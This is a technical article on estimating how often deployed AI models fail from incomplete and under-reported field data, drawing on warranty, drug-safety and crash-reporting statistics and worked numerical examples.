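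The usual remedy is to contact a random sample of the units that reported nothing and ask how much they have been in use. Hu and Lawless (1997), in *Pseudolikelihood Estimation in a Class of Problems with Response-Related Missing Covariates*, build on versions of this idea that Suzuki published in 1985 and Kalbfleisch and Lawless in 1988. If *m* of *M* units failed, and the analyst follows up *n* of the others, each followed-up unit represents (*M* − *m*)/*n* units:

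log L = Σ log *f*(*t*ᵢ) + ((*M* − *m*)/*n*) × Σ log *S*(*c*ⱼ)

The first sum covers all the failures, and the second covers only the units in the follow-up sample. This is an estimate of the log-likelihood the analyst would have had with complete records. With a constant hazard, it leads to

λ = *m* / (Σ *t*ᵢ + ((*M* − *m*)/*n*) × Σ *c*ⱼ)

Suppose 1,000 companies registered to download a model, and 20 of them reported a first failure after 10 million tasks in all. The developer contacts 49 of the other 980 at random and learns that together they have run 24.5 million tasks without a failure. Each company contacted represents 20 companies, so the estimated total is 10 + 20 × 24.5 = 500 million tasks, and the estimated rate is 20 / 500 = 0.04 failures per million tasks. Dividing the 20 failures by only the 10 million tasks of the companies that reported them would give 2 per million, which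 is 50 times too high.

Hu and Lawless tested how large the follow-up sample has to be. They simulated 4,000 products, half of which had a feature that made them fail 2.7 times as often. About 10% of the products failed under observation. They called estimates from the failures alone "too imprecise to be very useful". The estimated ratio between the two groups' failure rates had a standard error of a factor of five in either direction. Following up 5% of the unfailed products, about 180 of them, reduced the standard error to about 20%. With complete records it would have been 13%.

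Use of an AI model may be much more uneven than in these simulations. If one of the 980 companies had run 490 million tasks, the true rate in the example would be about 0.02 per million. The sample would miss this company 95% of the time, and the estimate would then be twice the true rate. If the sample did include the company, its 490 million tasks would have a weight of 20 and count as 9.8 billion, and the estimate would be a tenth of the true rate. The developer should therefore contact every heavy user it can identify, give each a weight of 1, and sample only the rest.

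The same method can reduce the uncertainty about the 30 silent deployers. Suppose the developer calls ten of them, chosen at random, and learns that four have had a class C failure, which rules out the assumption that silence means no failures. Together the ten ran 13 million tasks, counting each deployer's tasks up to its first failure or, if it had none, the day of the call. Each of the ten represents three silent deployers, so their failures and tasks are multiplied by three, and the estimate becomes (20 + 12)/(150 + 39), or 0.17 per million tasks. The number of silent deployers with a failure could plausibly be from 5 to 20, which puts the rate between about 0.13 and 0.21, before allowing for chance in the failures themselves.

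These calculations assume that every company in the sample answers. If 19 of the 49 companies don't reply, dividing the 980 by the 30 that did is right only if both groups use the model equally on average. Companies that stopped using the model after a week probably have little interest in answering questions about it, so dividing by 30 would overstate the exposure and understate the failure rate. A second round of calls to the companies that didn't reply is more useful than a larger first sample with the same response rate.

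Wu points out that an analyst studying one type of failure may not need a survey, because products returned for a different fault show how long they had run without this one. A developer could similarly use reports from companies that report only minor errors, but heavy users would again be over-represented among them.

A follow-up also requires a list of deployers to sample from. A developer that asks companies to register before they download the model has one, although it leaves out anyone who got the weights elsewhere. If anyone can download the model anonymously, the developer has no such list and can't use this method to estimate a rate.

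### Unknown start dates

Even with a complete list of companies, the developer may not know when each one started to use the model. For the equivalent problem of unknown sale dates, Ye and Ng, in *On Analysis of Incomplete Field Failure Data*, treat the sales lag *X*, the time from shipment to sale, and the lifetime *T* as two random quantities. If *N* units were shipped on the same day and *C* of them led to a claim, the likelihood is

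L = (1 − *P*)^(*N*−*C*) × ∏ *f*(*x*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ)

Here *f* is the joint density of lag and lifetime, and *P* is the probability that a unit is sold and fails under warranty before the day of the analysis. Every unit without a claim contributes the same factor, 1 − *P*, whether it is in use or still unsold. When most units have no claim, this likelihood is nearly flat around its maximum, and small numerical errors in *P* add up over hundreds of units. In Ye and Ng's simulations, a direct search for the maximum failed to converge when more than about 80% of the units had no claim.

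They use a stochastic expectation-maximisation algorithm instead, which repeatedly fills in the missing values at random:

1. Start with a guess at the distributions of lag and lifetime.
2. For each unit without a claim, draw a lag and a lifetime from these distributions. If the pair would have led to a claim, discard it and draw again.
3. Fit the distributions again, treating the drawn values as real data.
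4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically about a thousand times. Discard the early rounds and average the estimates from the others.

One of their data sets covers 589 car components made in a single month and sold with an 18-month warranty. After 54 months, the manufacturer had received 66 claims. The algorithm gave a median sales lag of about 5 months and a Weibull lifetime with β = 1.79 and η = 59.5 months. These values imply 11% of components fail under warranty, which matches the 66 claims. The missing dates hardly affect that percentage here, because under the fitted lag distribution 99% of the components were sold within 36 months, so nearly all had completed their warranty by the time of the analysis.

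Start dates matter much more soon after a release. Ye and Ng also analysed a telecommunications product 18 months after shipment, when only 26 of 1,838 units had come back. They also had 100 records of installation lags and 100 of reporting delays from an older product. Even so, their estimate of η was 721 months with a standard error of 683, and it was unstable from one round to the next.

The failure rate during the 18 months is much easier to estimate than the lifetime. Under the fitted lags and delays, the average unit had been in service for about 14 months. With a constant hazard, 26 failures among 1,838 units come to about 1 failure per 1,000 months of service, with a standard error of 20%. The estimate of η is very uncertain because it extrapolates from 18 months of data to a lifetime of 60 years. A developer that wants only the current failure rate can avoid this extrapolation by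 not fitting a lifetime distribution.

The AI counterpart of the sales lag is the time from download to deployment. Say that 1,000 companies download a model on 1 January, and 30 have reported a first failure by the end of June. The rate depends heavily on when they started:

| Assumption | Company-months of use | First failures per 1,000 company-months |
|---|---|---|
| All deploy at once | about 6,000 | 5 |
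| All deploy after three months | about 3,000 | 10 |
| 60% deploy after three months, the rest never | about 1,800 | 17 |

Ye and Ng's model has no equivalent of the last row, because it assumes that every unit is eventually sold. A developer would have to add a share of companies that never deploy the model, and the failure reports contain almost no information about that share. The lag among companies that report failures is also unrepresentative, because those that deployed early had more time to encounter one. The developer should therefore use the follow-up survey to find out whether and when each company deployed the model. For API customers, billing records show the date of the first request, but that may have been a test months before the product went live.

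### Why a falling hazard need not mean improvement

Unlike a gearbox, a model with fixed weights doesn't wear out, so reading a million invoices doesn't make it more likely to misread the next one. An agent that keeps a memory between tasks is a partial exception, since Pan and colleagues list reliance on stale memory as a cause of agent failures. If the hazard changes with use, the developer should look for an explanation other than wear. When a deployer switches to a new model version, observation of the old version ends and the time to failure of the new one is counted from zero.

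One explanation is that deployers differ more than gearboxes of the same type, which are nearly identical. One deployer may process clean printed invoices and another crumpled receipts. Suppose that half of the deployers have 0.4 failures per million tasks and half have 0.05. The average hazard is 0.225 at the start. After 5 million tasks, only 14% of the first group have not yet failed, compared with 78% of the second, so the average hazard among those left is 0.10. The average has more than halved, although no deployer's failure rate has changed. A Weibull fit would give a β below 1, which someone could easily mistake for evidence that the model improves with use.

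The transformer data contained a similar mixture. Seven units had failed within five years because of defects, not ageing. Including these failures made the hazard look roughly constant, although the engineers knew that insulation degrades. Hong and colleagues therefore treated the seven as censored at the time they failed, and fitted old and new designs separately. A developer can likewise fit separate curves to deployers that do different types of work, or pool them with a method that lets their rates differ.

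### Failures that recur

Warranty analysts often study a part's first failure because the part is then replaced. But a deployer usually keeps using the same model after a failure and may have many more failures. An analysis of first failures leaves out the later ones, so it counts a deployer with one wrong payment the same as a deployer with forty.

Counting only first failures can make the rate too low. Suppose the 20 deployers with a class C failure ran another 60 million tasks after their first one and reported 24 more such failures. Their rate over those tasks is 24/60, or 0.40 per million, compared with 0.133 from first failures. Deployers with difficult work have failures early, and the first-failure analysis then excludes the rest of their tasks. Including all the failures and tasks of the 70 deployers that responded gives 44/210, or 0.21 per million.

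Treating each gap between failures as a new lifetime and applying the Kaplan-Meier estimate to the gaps gives wrong results, as *Nonparametric Estimation of Successive Duration Times under Dependent Censoring* explains. Observation of the second gap starts only when the first one ends, so a deployer with a long first gap has little time left to complete a second. If a deployer's gaps tend to be similar in length, long second gaps are the most likely to be cut short, so the censoring depends on the gap lengths the analyst is trying to estimate.

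The usual replacement is a recurrent-event model, which describes the running count of each deployer's failures. Its basic quantity is the intensity, the expected number of new failures per unit of exposure given what has happened so far. If the intensity is constant, the estimate is again failures divided by exposure, but now includes every failure and the exposure after each one. Without that assumption, the analyst can add up *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ over the failure times, keeping deployers in *n*ᵢ after they fail. If 3 failures happen while 50 deployers are under observation and 2 more while 20 are, the expected number of failures per deployer is 3/50 + 2/20 = 0.16.

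A Poisson regression can show how the rate changes over time or differs between groups:

log(expected failures) = log(exposure) + α + β × month

In this formula, α sets the level of the rate and β sets its monthly change (β is not the Weibull shape). Pan and colleagues fitted this model to the disengagements of self-driving test cars, using miles as exposure. Waymo's rate fell by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points under the Poisson assumption. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as a Poisson distribution allows. Correcting for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, which made the decline indistinguishable from zero. Cruise's decline of 7% a month remained clear.

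Pan and colleagues suggest using the same models for AI agents, with task-hours or tool calls as exposure and the model version, tools and memory policy as explanatory variables. They add that no public repository yet records agents' failures in the field with this information. A developer that collects monthly statements from its deployers would have most of the data needed to fit these models.

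### Deployers that leave because of failures

Both survival and recurrent-event analysis normally assume that observation ends for reasons unrelated to failure. Kaplan and Meier, in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, warn that in practice this assumption "deserves careful scrutiny". It holds if observation ends because the developer stops collecting reports on 30 June. If a deployer cancels its contract because the model paid the wrong supplier, the censoring is informative, meaning the end of the record is evidence of failure.

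Suppose 20 deployers each have a first failure, but only 10 report it and the other 10 cancel without giving a reason. The developer would count 10 failures and 10 censored records. The total number of tasks would be the same as if all 20 had reported, so the estimated failure rate would be half the true one.

Informative censoring can cause bias even if deployers report every failure. Lawless and Cook (2019), in *A new perspective on loss to follow-up*, work through a case in which an unobserved trait multiplies both a unit's failure rate and its rate of leaving. For deployers, the trait might be how difficult their work is. It has a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance φ, the average failure rate is λ, and the average rate of leaving is α. Among deployers that have neither failed nor left by *t*, the failure rate is

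λ / (1 + φ(λ + α)*t*)

If no deployers left, the failure rate among those that had not yet failed would be λ/(1 + φλ*t*). With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.2 per million tasks and φ = 1, that rate would be 0.05 per million after 10 million tasks. When deployers do leave, the rate among those remaining is 0.025 per million. The developer would therefore underestimate the failure rate by half, because the deployers most likely to fail are also the most likely to have left.

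Analysts cannot tell from the censored data whether this has happened unless they make further assumptions that are just as untestable. Lawless and Cook recommend tracing studies, in which researchers contact a sample of those who left. In one of their examples, a lupus clinic in Toronto had more than 1,800 patients in its registry, some of whom stopped attending. Researchers traced patients to find out whether they were still alive, because those who stay away might be healthier or sicker than those who keep coming.

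A developer can trace former deployers in the same way. This is usually easier than tracing patients, because a deployer that stops using the model can't have further failures with it, whereas a patient who leaves a clinic can still die of the disease. The developer therefore only needs to ask about failures that happened before the deployer left. The exception is a deployer that has moved to a cloud platform or to downloaded weights. It still uses the model, possibly with different settings and a different failure rate, but the developer can no longer observe that use.

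Until the developer has traced the deployers that cancelled, it can calculate a range, as it did for the silent deployers. If 8 of the 50 deployers that confirmed no failures have since cancelled, up to 8 more first failures may have happened just before they left. The rate for the 70 deployers that responded would then be between 20/150 and 28/150, or 0.133 to 0.187 first failures per million tasks.

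## Estimating how many failures are never reported

The developer still has to divide the corrected 2.0 reports per million tasks by the reporting share to get the failure rate. A share between 5% and 50% gives a rate between 40 and 4 failures per million, and the developer has to use information from outside the reports to narrow this range.

### Why a better model of the reports does not help

Real failures come in clusters, but an analyst can't use the clustering to estimate the share of failures that people report. Suppose monthly failures follow a negative binomial distribution with mean μ and clustering parameter *k*, and people report each failure with the same probability *p*. The monthly reports then follow a negative binomial distribution with mean *p*μ and the same *k*, so the developer can estimate *k* and the product *p*μ, but not *p* alone.

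The timing of reports doesn't help either. Wang, Ye and colleagues, in *Analysis of Field Return Data With Failed-But-Not-Reported Events*, study owners who make no claim when a product fails under warranty. If *f*(*t*) is the density of failures at age *t*, and *q*(*t*) is the probability that the owner doesn't report a failure at that age, claims arrive with density *f*(*t*) × (1 − *q*(*t*)). When claims fall by half in the second year, the product may be failing half as often, or owners may be reporting a smaller share of failures. Wang and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to check either explanation with claims alone.

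A Bayesian model gives a single estimate of the failure rate, but that estimate depends on the analyst's prior for the share of failures that are reported. An analyst who is confident that the share is near 10% will estimate about 20 failures per million, while one who is confident that it is near 40% will estimate about 5. Ten times as many reports would make the reported rate of 2.0 per million more precise, but the two estimates would stay just as far apart.

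### Reporting shares in medicine and manufacturing

Drug regulators rely on voluntary reports of side effects, and researchers have often compared these reports with the results of intensive patient monitoring. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) collects 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share of reactions reported was 6%, and the middle half of the studies had shares between 2% and 18%. Even in 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share was only 15%.

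Single studies vary even more. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Only 4% of those cases reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file.

Product owners report more often because a claim gets them a repair. Wang and colleagues' example is an appliance with a two-year warranty. Sensors tracked 1,105 of the units, and 115 of these failed (10.4%). Owners of another 5,126 untracked units made 490 claims (9.6%). Dividing the second percentage by the first gives a share of 92%, although chance alone would allow anything from about 75% to 100%. In the fitted model, owners report almost every failure in the first year and only about half of those at the end of the second. (To protect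 the manufacturer, Wang and colleagues simulated these data from their analysis of the real product.)

| Setting | Reporting share | Failure rate if 2.0 reports per million had this share |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis in Canada | 4% | 50 |
| Adverse drug reactions, median study | 6% | 33 |
| Specific serious drug reactions, median study | 15% | 13 |
| Severe skin reactions at one Australian centre | 72% | 2.8 |
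| Appliance under warranty | 92% | 2.2 |

Borrowing a share from another field would therefore let the developer choose almost any failure rate it liked.

### Failures that users do not notice

Users of an AI model often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, because they asked the question to find out the answer. If a model enters 1,450 euros instead of 1,540, the number looks normal to anyone who doesn't have the invoice at hand. The reporting share can't exceed the share of failures that somebody notices, so if users notice 30% of failures, making reporting easier can't raise the reporting share above 30%.

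Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used an AI model to classify 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The classifier labeled 62,557 of them as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of these the user gave no sign of a problem, in 12% the problem was visible, and the other 9% were mixed. In one of the most common patterns, ChatGPT stated a wrong answer with full confidence and the user accepted it.

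These percentages measure how often failures leave a visible sign in the conversation, not how often users report them. A user who types "that's wrong" into the chat has noticed the failure but hasn't necessarily reported it, and a user who leaves without replying may have noticed it too. In 63% of all the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so never responded to the answer. When Potts and Sudhof left these out, the share of failures without a visible sign fell to 50%. Visible failures were especially common in software development, where users can run the code and see whether it works. The share of failures that users report probably differs between products, and so between deployers, for the same reason.

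Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible by the same standard. But no user read the new answers, so the test can't show whether users would have complained about them.

Users rarely report even the problems they notice. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software engineers who used a coding assistant inside Google. In nine weeks, the engineers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. An automated analysis of their next messages found about 2,500 turns with a negative reaction. Even if every click had been a thumbs down on one of these turns, the engineers would have rated only 8% of the responses that displeased them. Displeasure is also an imperfect measure of failure because, as Nam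 and colleagues point out, a user may be satisfied with an answer that is subtly wrong.

Monitoring software also misses failures. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, examined 36 publicly documented incidents and found that 19 of them, or 53%, had raised no monitoring alert. People discovered them through audits, manual reviews or user complaints. Several features of this collection make the 53% a poor estimate for AI failures in general:

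- The incidents come from court documents, regulatory filings, company postmortems and the press, so most of them are severe. One source is the inquiry into Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting software, which isn't an AI model.
- Bajaj alone decided which incidents had raised no alert. A second engineer labelled 20 incidents, but the reported agreement concerns the type of failure.
- Five of the 19 are failures of the monitoring itself, which Bajaj's definition makes silent. Without this type, the figure is 14 of 31, or 45%.
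- All 36 incidents eventually came to light. A failure that nobody ever discovered can't be in the collection, which makes the 53% too low. But an alert that works may stop a failure before it becomes news, which makes it too high. Kumar and colleagues mention this second bias in their own registry, where controls that held seldom appear.

An incident without an alert may still be reported, since some of the 19 were discovered because users complained. But the collection shows that a developer can't assume its deployers' monitoring will catch failures that users miss.

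Public databases miss far more failures. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots gave 4 million bad responses about suicide or self-harm in 2025, but they found six individual cases in the AI Incident Database. The comparison is loose because most bad responses don't lead to a recorded injury, but nobody could estimate the 4 million from those six cases alone.

### Auditing a random sample

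The most direct way to learn the share is to check a random sample of tasks for failures, whether or not anyone reported them. Suppose the developer audits 6 million tasks from the running example, and reviewers find 48 failures, 12 of which also appear in the field reports.

- reporting share = 12/48 = 25%, with a 95% interval of 15 to 39%
- failure rate = 48/6 = 8 per million tasks, with a 95% interval of 5.9 to 10.6

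The audit therefore gives the failure rate without using the reports. Dividing the 2.0 reports per million by the share of failures reported also gives 8 per million, but the range is wider, from 5.1 to 13.3, because the share depends on only 12 reported failures, while the audit's rate depends on all 48.

A better way to use the reports is to add instead of dividing. Every failure is either reported or unreported. The developer already knows the rate of reported failures from its 176 reports, and it needs the audit only for the rest:

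failure rate = reported failures per million + unreported failures per million = 2.0 + 36/6 = 8.0

The interval is now 6.2 to 10.3, slightly narrower than the interval from the audit alone. The improvement is small because three quarters of the failures are unreported, and the reports carry no information about those. If 90% of failures were reported, most of the estimate would come from the reports, and the audit would have to estimate only the remaining tenth.

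Claims helped much more in simulations by Wang and colleagues. With 1,000 tracked products, raising the number of untracked products from 5,000 to 50,000 cut the errors in the estimated lifetime distribution by about two thirds. But the simulated owners reported nearly every early failure, so the researchers could estimate the failure rate directly from early claims. An AI developer can't count on a period of nearly complete reporting.

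The reports are still useful because they arrive every month, while an audit of this size may take place once a year. They also cover failures that are too rare for the audit to find reliably. At 0.21 class C failures (those in which someone pays the wrong amount) per million tasks, an audit of 6 million tasks would find 1.3 on average and would have a 28% chance of finding none.

The developer has to wait before it compares the audit with the reports. In the example, only 40% of the eventual reports arrive in the month of the failure. If the 48 failures had all happened in April and the developer checked at the end of the month, it would find about 5 reports and conclude that only 10% of failures are ever reported. Reviewers also shouldn't know which tasks have a report, or they may search those more carefully. If reviewers tell deployers about the failures they find, the deployers may report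 ones they would otherwise have missed.

If the developer can't match audited failures to reports, for example because the reports lack identifiers, they can divide the rate of reported failures by the rate found in the audit. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison between spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold and the reactions that an active surveillance study found per 10,000 doses used. In the running example, dividing the reported rate of 2.0 by the audited rate of 8 again gives 25% as the share of failures reported. The range is 19 to 34%, narrower than before because the calculation uses all 176 reports. But both rates must use the same definition of failure, and any false reports left in the 2.0 will raise the estimated share.

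### When the audit itself makes mistakes

At one minute per task, reviewing 6 million tasks would take 100,000 hours. A classifier, usually another AI model, therefore has to select the suspicious tasks. When failures are this rare, even an excellent classifier raises more false alarms than true ones. Suppose it detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags one correct task in 100,000. Among 6 million tasks with 48 failures, it would flag about 103, of which 43 are failures and 60 are not. If the developer knows both error rates, it can correct for them:

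failures = (flags − tasks × false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (103 − 60)/0.9 = 48. But the result is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 1.5 in 100,000, the classifier would flag about 133 tasks, and a developer that still assumed 1 in 100,000 would calculate 81 failures. Reviewers should therefore check every flagged task, which is easy when there are only a hundred or so. The developer then only has to adjust the 43 confirmed failures for those the classifier missed, which gives 43/0.9 = 48.

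Agreement between two classifiers is a poor substitute for this check. Potts and Sudhof's two AI annotators disagreed about the type of failure, if any, in 6% of conversations, which matters little when more than half of the conversations contain a failure. But in a search for 8 failures per million tasks, the same rate would mean disagreement on 60,000 tasks per million.

The detection rate is harder to measure. Checking unflagged tasks at random hardly helps. If reviewers examine 10,000 of them and find no failures, the failure rate among unflagged tasks could still be as high as 300 per million, or 1,800 missed failures in the audit. Reviewers learn more from tasks that the classifier scored just below its threshold, as long as the analysis weights each sampled task correctly.

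The developer can also test the classifier on known failures, but most of these come from field reports, and a failure that a bookkeeper noticed is probably easier for a classifier to detect too. Suppose the classifier detects 75% of reported failures but only 50% of unreported ones. Of the 48 failures in the sample, reviewers would then confirm 9 reported and 18 unreported. A developer who had tested the classifier only on reported failures would divide these 27 by 75% and estimate 36 failures, or 6 per million instead of 8. The share of failures that were reported would appear to be 9/27, or 33%, instead of 25%. The test set therefore needs failures that nobody reported, for example from an earlier audit in which people read every task.

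Human reviewers also make mistakes. An invoice is easy to audit because the correct total is printed on it, but a reviewer who reads a legal summary without looking up the cases will accept the same invented citation that the lawyer did. The audit will then miss the same failures that users miss.

### Comparing two incomplete lists

Capture-recapture needs no audit. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake. They mark a first catch, release it, and see what fraction of a second catch has marks. A developer can treat two separate channels of reports as the two catches. Suppose deployers report 300 failures, users complain directly to the developer about 100, and 25 failures are on both lists. The deployers reported 25 of the 100 failures that users complained about. If they are equally likely to report any other failure, their 300 reports are also 25% of the total:

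total failures = (first list × second list) / overlap = 300 × 100 / 25 = 1,200

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, and in the running example it matches the true number exactly. Chapman's version, which corrects a bias in small samples, adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. It gives 1,168, with a 95% interval of about 805 to 1,530.

The method assumes that a failure on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. Severe failures break this assumption, because both the deployer and the user are more likely to report them. In the following table, the true total is still 1,200, but the overlap rises to 50:

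| | True failures | Deployer reports | User complaints | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| Minor | 1,100 | 220 | 50 | 10 | 1,100 |
| Without separating them | 1,200 | 300 | 100 | 50 | 600 |

The combined estimate is half the true number. Estimating severe and minor failures separately corrects the underestimate here, because the two lists are independent within each group.

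Unnoticed failures produce the same error, and grouping by severity can't correct it. Suppose nobody can detect 600 of the 1,200 failures, and that deployers report half of the other 600 while users independently complain about a sixth. The lists again have 300 and 100 entries with an overlap of 50, so the estimate is still 600. This is the number of failures that someone could have reported, and it omits the 600 that nobody could detect. This is a serious weakness for AI models, because most of their failures may go unnoticed.

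Other problems make the estimate too high. If users who have complained to the deployer don't also write to the developer, fewer failures appear on both lists. With 10 failures on both, the estimate would be 3,000. The estimate is also too high if the developer fails to match records of the same failure. If it overlooks 5 of the 25 matches, it gets 1,500.

With a third list, the analyst can estimate how strongly the lists in each pair depend on each other, but still has to make an assumption about all three together that can't be tested with the data. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested such methods on AI agents' logs, where the true number of actions was known. In one experiment, Theodoro shut down and restarted the components that forward the logs, so that records really went missing. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs.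 Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical problems, and counting them as misses gives 269 of 300.

This success depended on using a different type of record, the final state of the system, alongside two kinds of log. The final state shows what an action changed even if its log entries are gone. When Theodoro used only the logs, which lost records at the same time, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs.

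In simulations, Theodoro also found that the method can fail without warning. When logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state didn't show, the interval contained the true count only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. Matching records by what an action did, instead of by an exact identifier, reduced the success rate in one environment from 95% to 40%. Theodoro concludes that analysts have to judge from the system's design whether the method's conditions hold, because they can't tell from the estimate. A developer should therefore choose lists that lose failures for different reasons. User complaints and a deployer's monthly bank reconciliation are a better pair than user complaints and support tickets, because complaints and tickets both depend on a customer being unhappy.

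### Planting failures and asking users

A developer can also plant failures and count how many are reported back to it. If deployers let it insert 100 wrong totals and it receives reports of 25, the estimated reporting rate is 25%, with a 95% interval of 18 to 34%. An audit would give only this overall rate, but here the developer can also ask the customers afterwards to find out at which step the other 75 were lost. For example, 71 customers might have noticed the error, 50 of them blamed the model, and 36 of those told the software company, which forwarded 25 of their reports.

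Planted failures have to be as hard to notice as real ones. If the planted totals are wrong by a factor of ten and customers report half of them, the developer will conclude that the model fails 4 times per million tasks instead of 8. The developer also has to remove the errors before anyone pays a wrong amount. If it removes them after a week, customers who check their accounts at the end of the month won't find them, and the measured share of failures that customers report will be too low.

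*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports a test of this kind in which the users were AI agents that relied on faulty tools. The agents treated explicit errors, such as a timeout, as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When a tool returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly. If agents that overlook a wrong value raise false alarms at the same rate, they really noticed only 44% of the wrong values:

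(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 44%

The same correction gives 88% for explicit errors. A developer that planted only timeouts would greatly overestimate how often agents notice failures. This overestimate matters more as agents take over work that people used to check.

Surveys cost less, but they cover only what people noticed and remember. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants described their own conversations with language models. They reported failures in 30.0% of conversations with follow-up prompts and 12.0% of those without, or about 23% overall. Google's engineers, who were not asked for ratings, gave favourable or unfavourable ratings to only 2% of their conversations. The people and products differ too much to calculate the share of failures reported from these two figures, but people clearly report failures when asked that they don't report through a feedback button.

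The number of failures people overlook is harder to estimate from a survey. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of those who answered a question about checking AI output, about 75% said they checked it at least some of the time. "At least some of the time" could mean checking every answer or one in fifty, and someone who checks an answer can still miss the mistake.

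People who never notice a failure may also believe that they would report one if they did. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 38% of the health professionals surveyed said they had not always reported the suspected reactions they knew of. Only 51% of the 77 who had reported at least one reaction said they always reported them, while 78% of the 55 who had never reported any said they would have if they had noticed one. A developer that surveys deployers who have reported no failures should expect them to say that they would have reported any they noticed.

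Surveys are more reliable for the steps after someone has noticed a failure. A developer could ask customers whether they reported the last wrong total they found, and plant errors to measure what share they find. If customers find half of the planted errors and report half of the errors they find, the estimated share of errors reported is 25%. For harms that are too private or diffuse for individual reports, Mengesha and colleagues recommend combining surveys of how common the harm is with data from the companies that provide the systems.

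### Calculating worst-case bounds

Some information will remain missing even after an audit. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds for such cases, which cover every value the missing data could take. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, consider his methods suitable for AI incident databases. For a failure rate, the calculation starts from a simple identity:

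failure rate = reviewed fraction × rate among reviewed tasks + unreviewed fraction × rate among unreviewed tasks

Suppose deployers that account for 10% of all tasks refuse the audit, and the model fails 8 times per million tasks at the other deployers. The overall failure rate is 7.2 per million if the model failed on none of the unreviewed tasks, and more than 100,000 per million if it failed on all of them. The width of this range always equals the unreviewed fraction of tasks, so for rare failures the upper bound is useless unless the developer adds an assumption. For example, if the model fails at most five times as often at the deployers that refused as at the others, the overall rate is between 7.2 and 11.2 per million. A reader who finds a factor of five too optimistic can use a larger one.

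Worst-case bounds work better for the share of failures that are reported. If 12 of the 48 audited failures definitely have a report and reviewers can't determine whether another 6 do, the share is between 12/48 (25%) and 18/48 (37.5%), before allowing for sampling error.

A developer without an audit can start from a failure rate it would consider unacceptable and calculate the reporting share that would imply it. If that rate is 20 failures per million and the developer receives 2.0 reports per million, it needs to know only whether the reporting share could be 10% or lower. The share is usually that low for drug reactions, and a small test with planted failures may be enough to find out whether the same is true of the developer's own deployers.

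## Comparing deployers that do not report alike

The 25% reporting share in the running example is an average over all deployers. If some report most of their failures and others hardly any, the number of reports from each depends more on how closely it watches the model than on how often the model fails. The best-documented case is in the United States, where carmakers have to report crashes of partly automated cars but differ greatly in how they learn of crashes.

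### The US crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required these reports since 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, contains the current rules. They distinguish Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver stays attentive, from automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5), which do all of the driving, in some cases only under certain conditions. A crash on a public road counts if the system was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

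| Deadline | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving systems |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company has notice of the crash | Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, or a vehicle needs towing |
| The 15th of the month after notice | No report required | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of expected damage, or with less if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

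Before June 2025, towing alone also made a Level 2 crash reportable, so counts from before and after that date are not comparable.

A company has notice of a crash as soon as it receives information from any source, including a news story, a complaint or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. Late reports can cost it up to $27,874 per violation per day. However, a company that never hears of a crash breaks no rule by not reporting it.

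The 2025 version also ended the monthly filings that companies used to send even when they had nothing new to report. This saves paperwork, but it makes a company without crashes look the same as one that has stopped reporting.

NHTSA publishes the data on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page, where it warns against treating the reported crashes as representative. Some cars automatically transmit data about a crash, called telemetry, to their maker almost immediately. Other makers may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them and mentions that the system was on. A maker with good telemetry may therefore report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. NHTSA also does not adjust the counts for exposure, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive.

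### How Ford learned of two fatal crashes

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free Level 2 mode hit a stationary car on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the stationary car's driver. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford learned of the crash on 8 March, 13 days later, from a post by the Mach-E's driver on an internet forum that Ford employees monitor. Ford obtained the police report and notified NHTSA the next day, so it met the one-day deadline that then applied to fatal crashes.

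On 3 March 2024, another Mach-E in the same mode hit stationary cars in Philadelphia, and two people died. Ford learned of the crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators asked it for details. The car had automatically called emergency services, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not show whether the hands-free system was on. Ford's telemetry programmes did not transmit airbag deployments either, because Ford had not designed them to detect reportable crashes.

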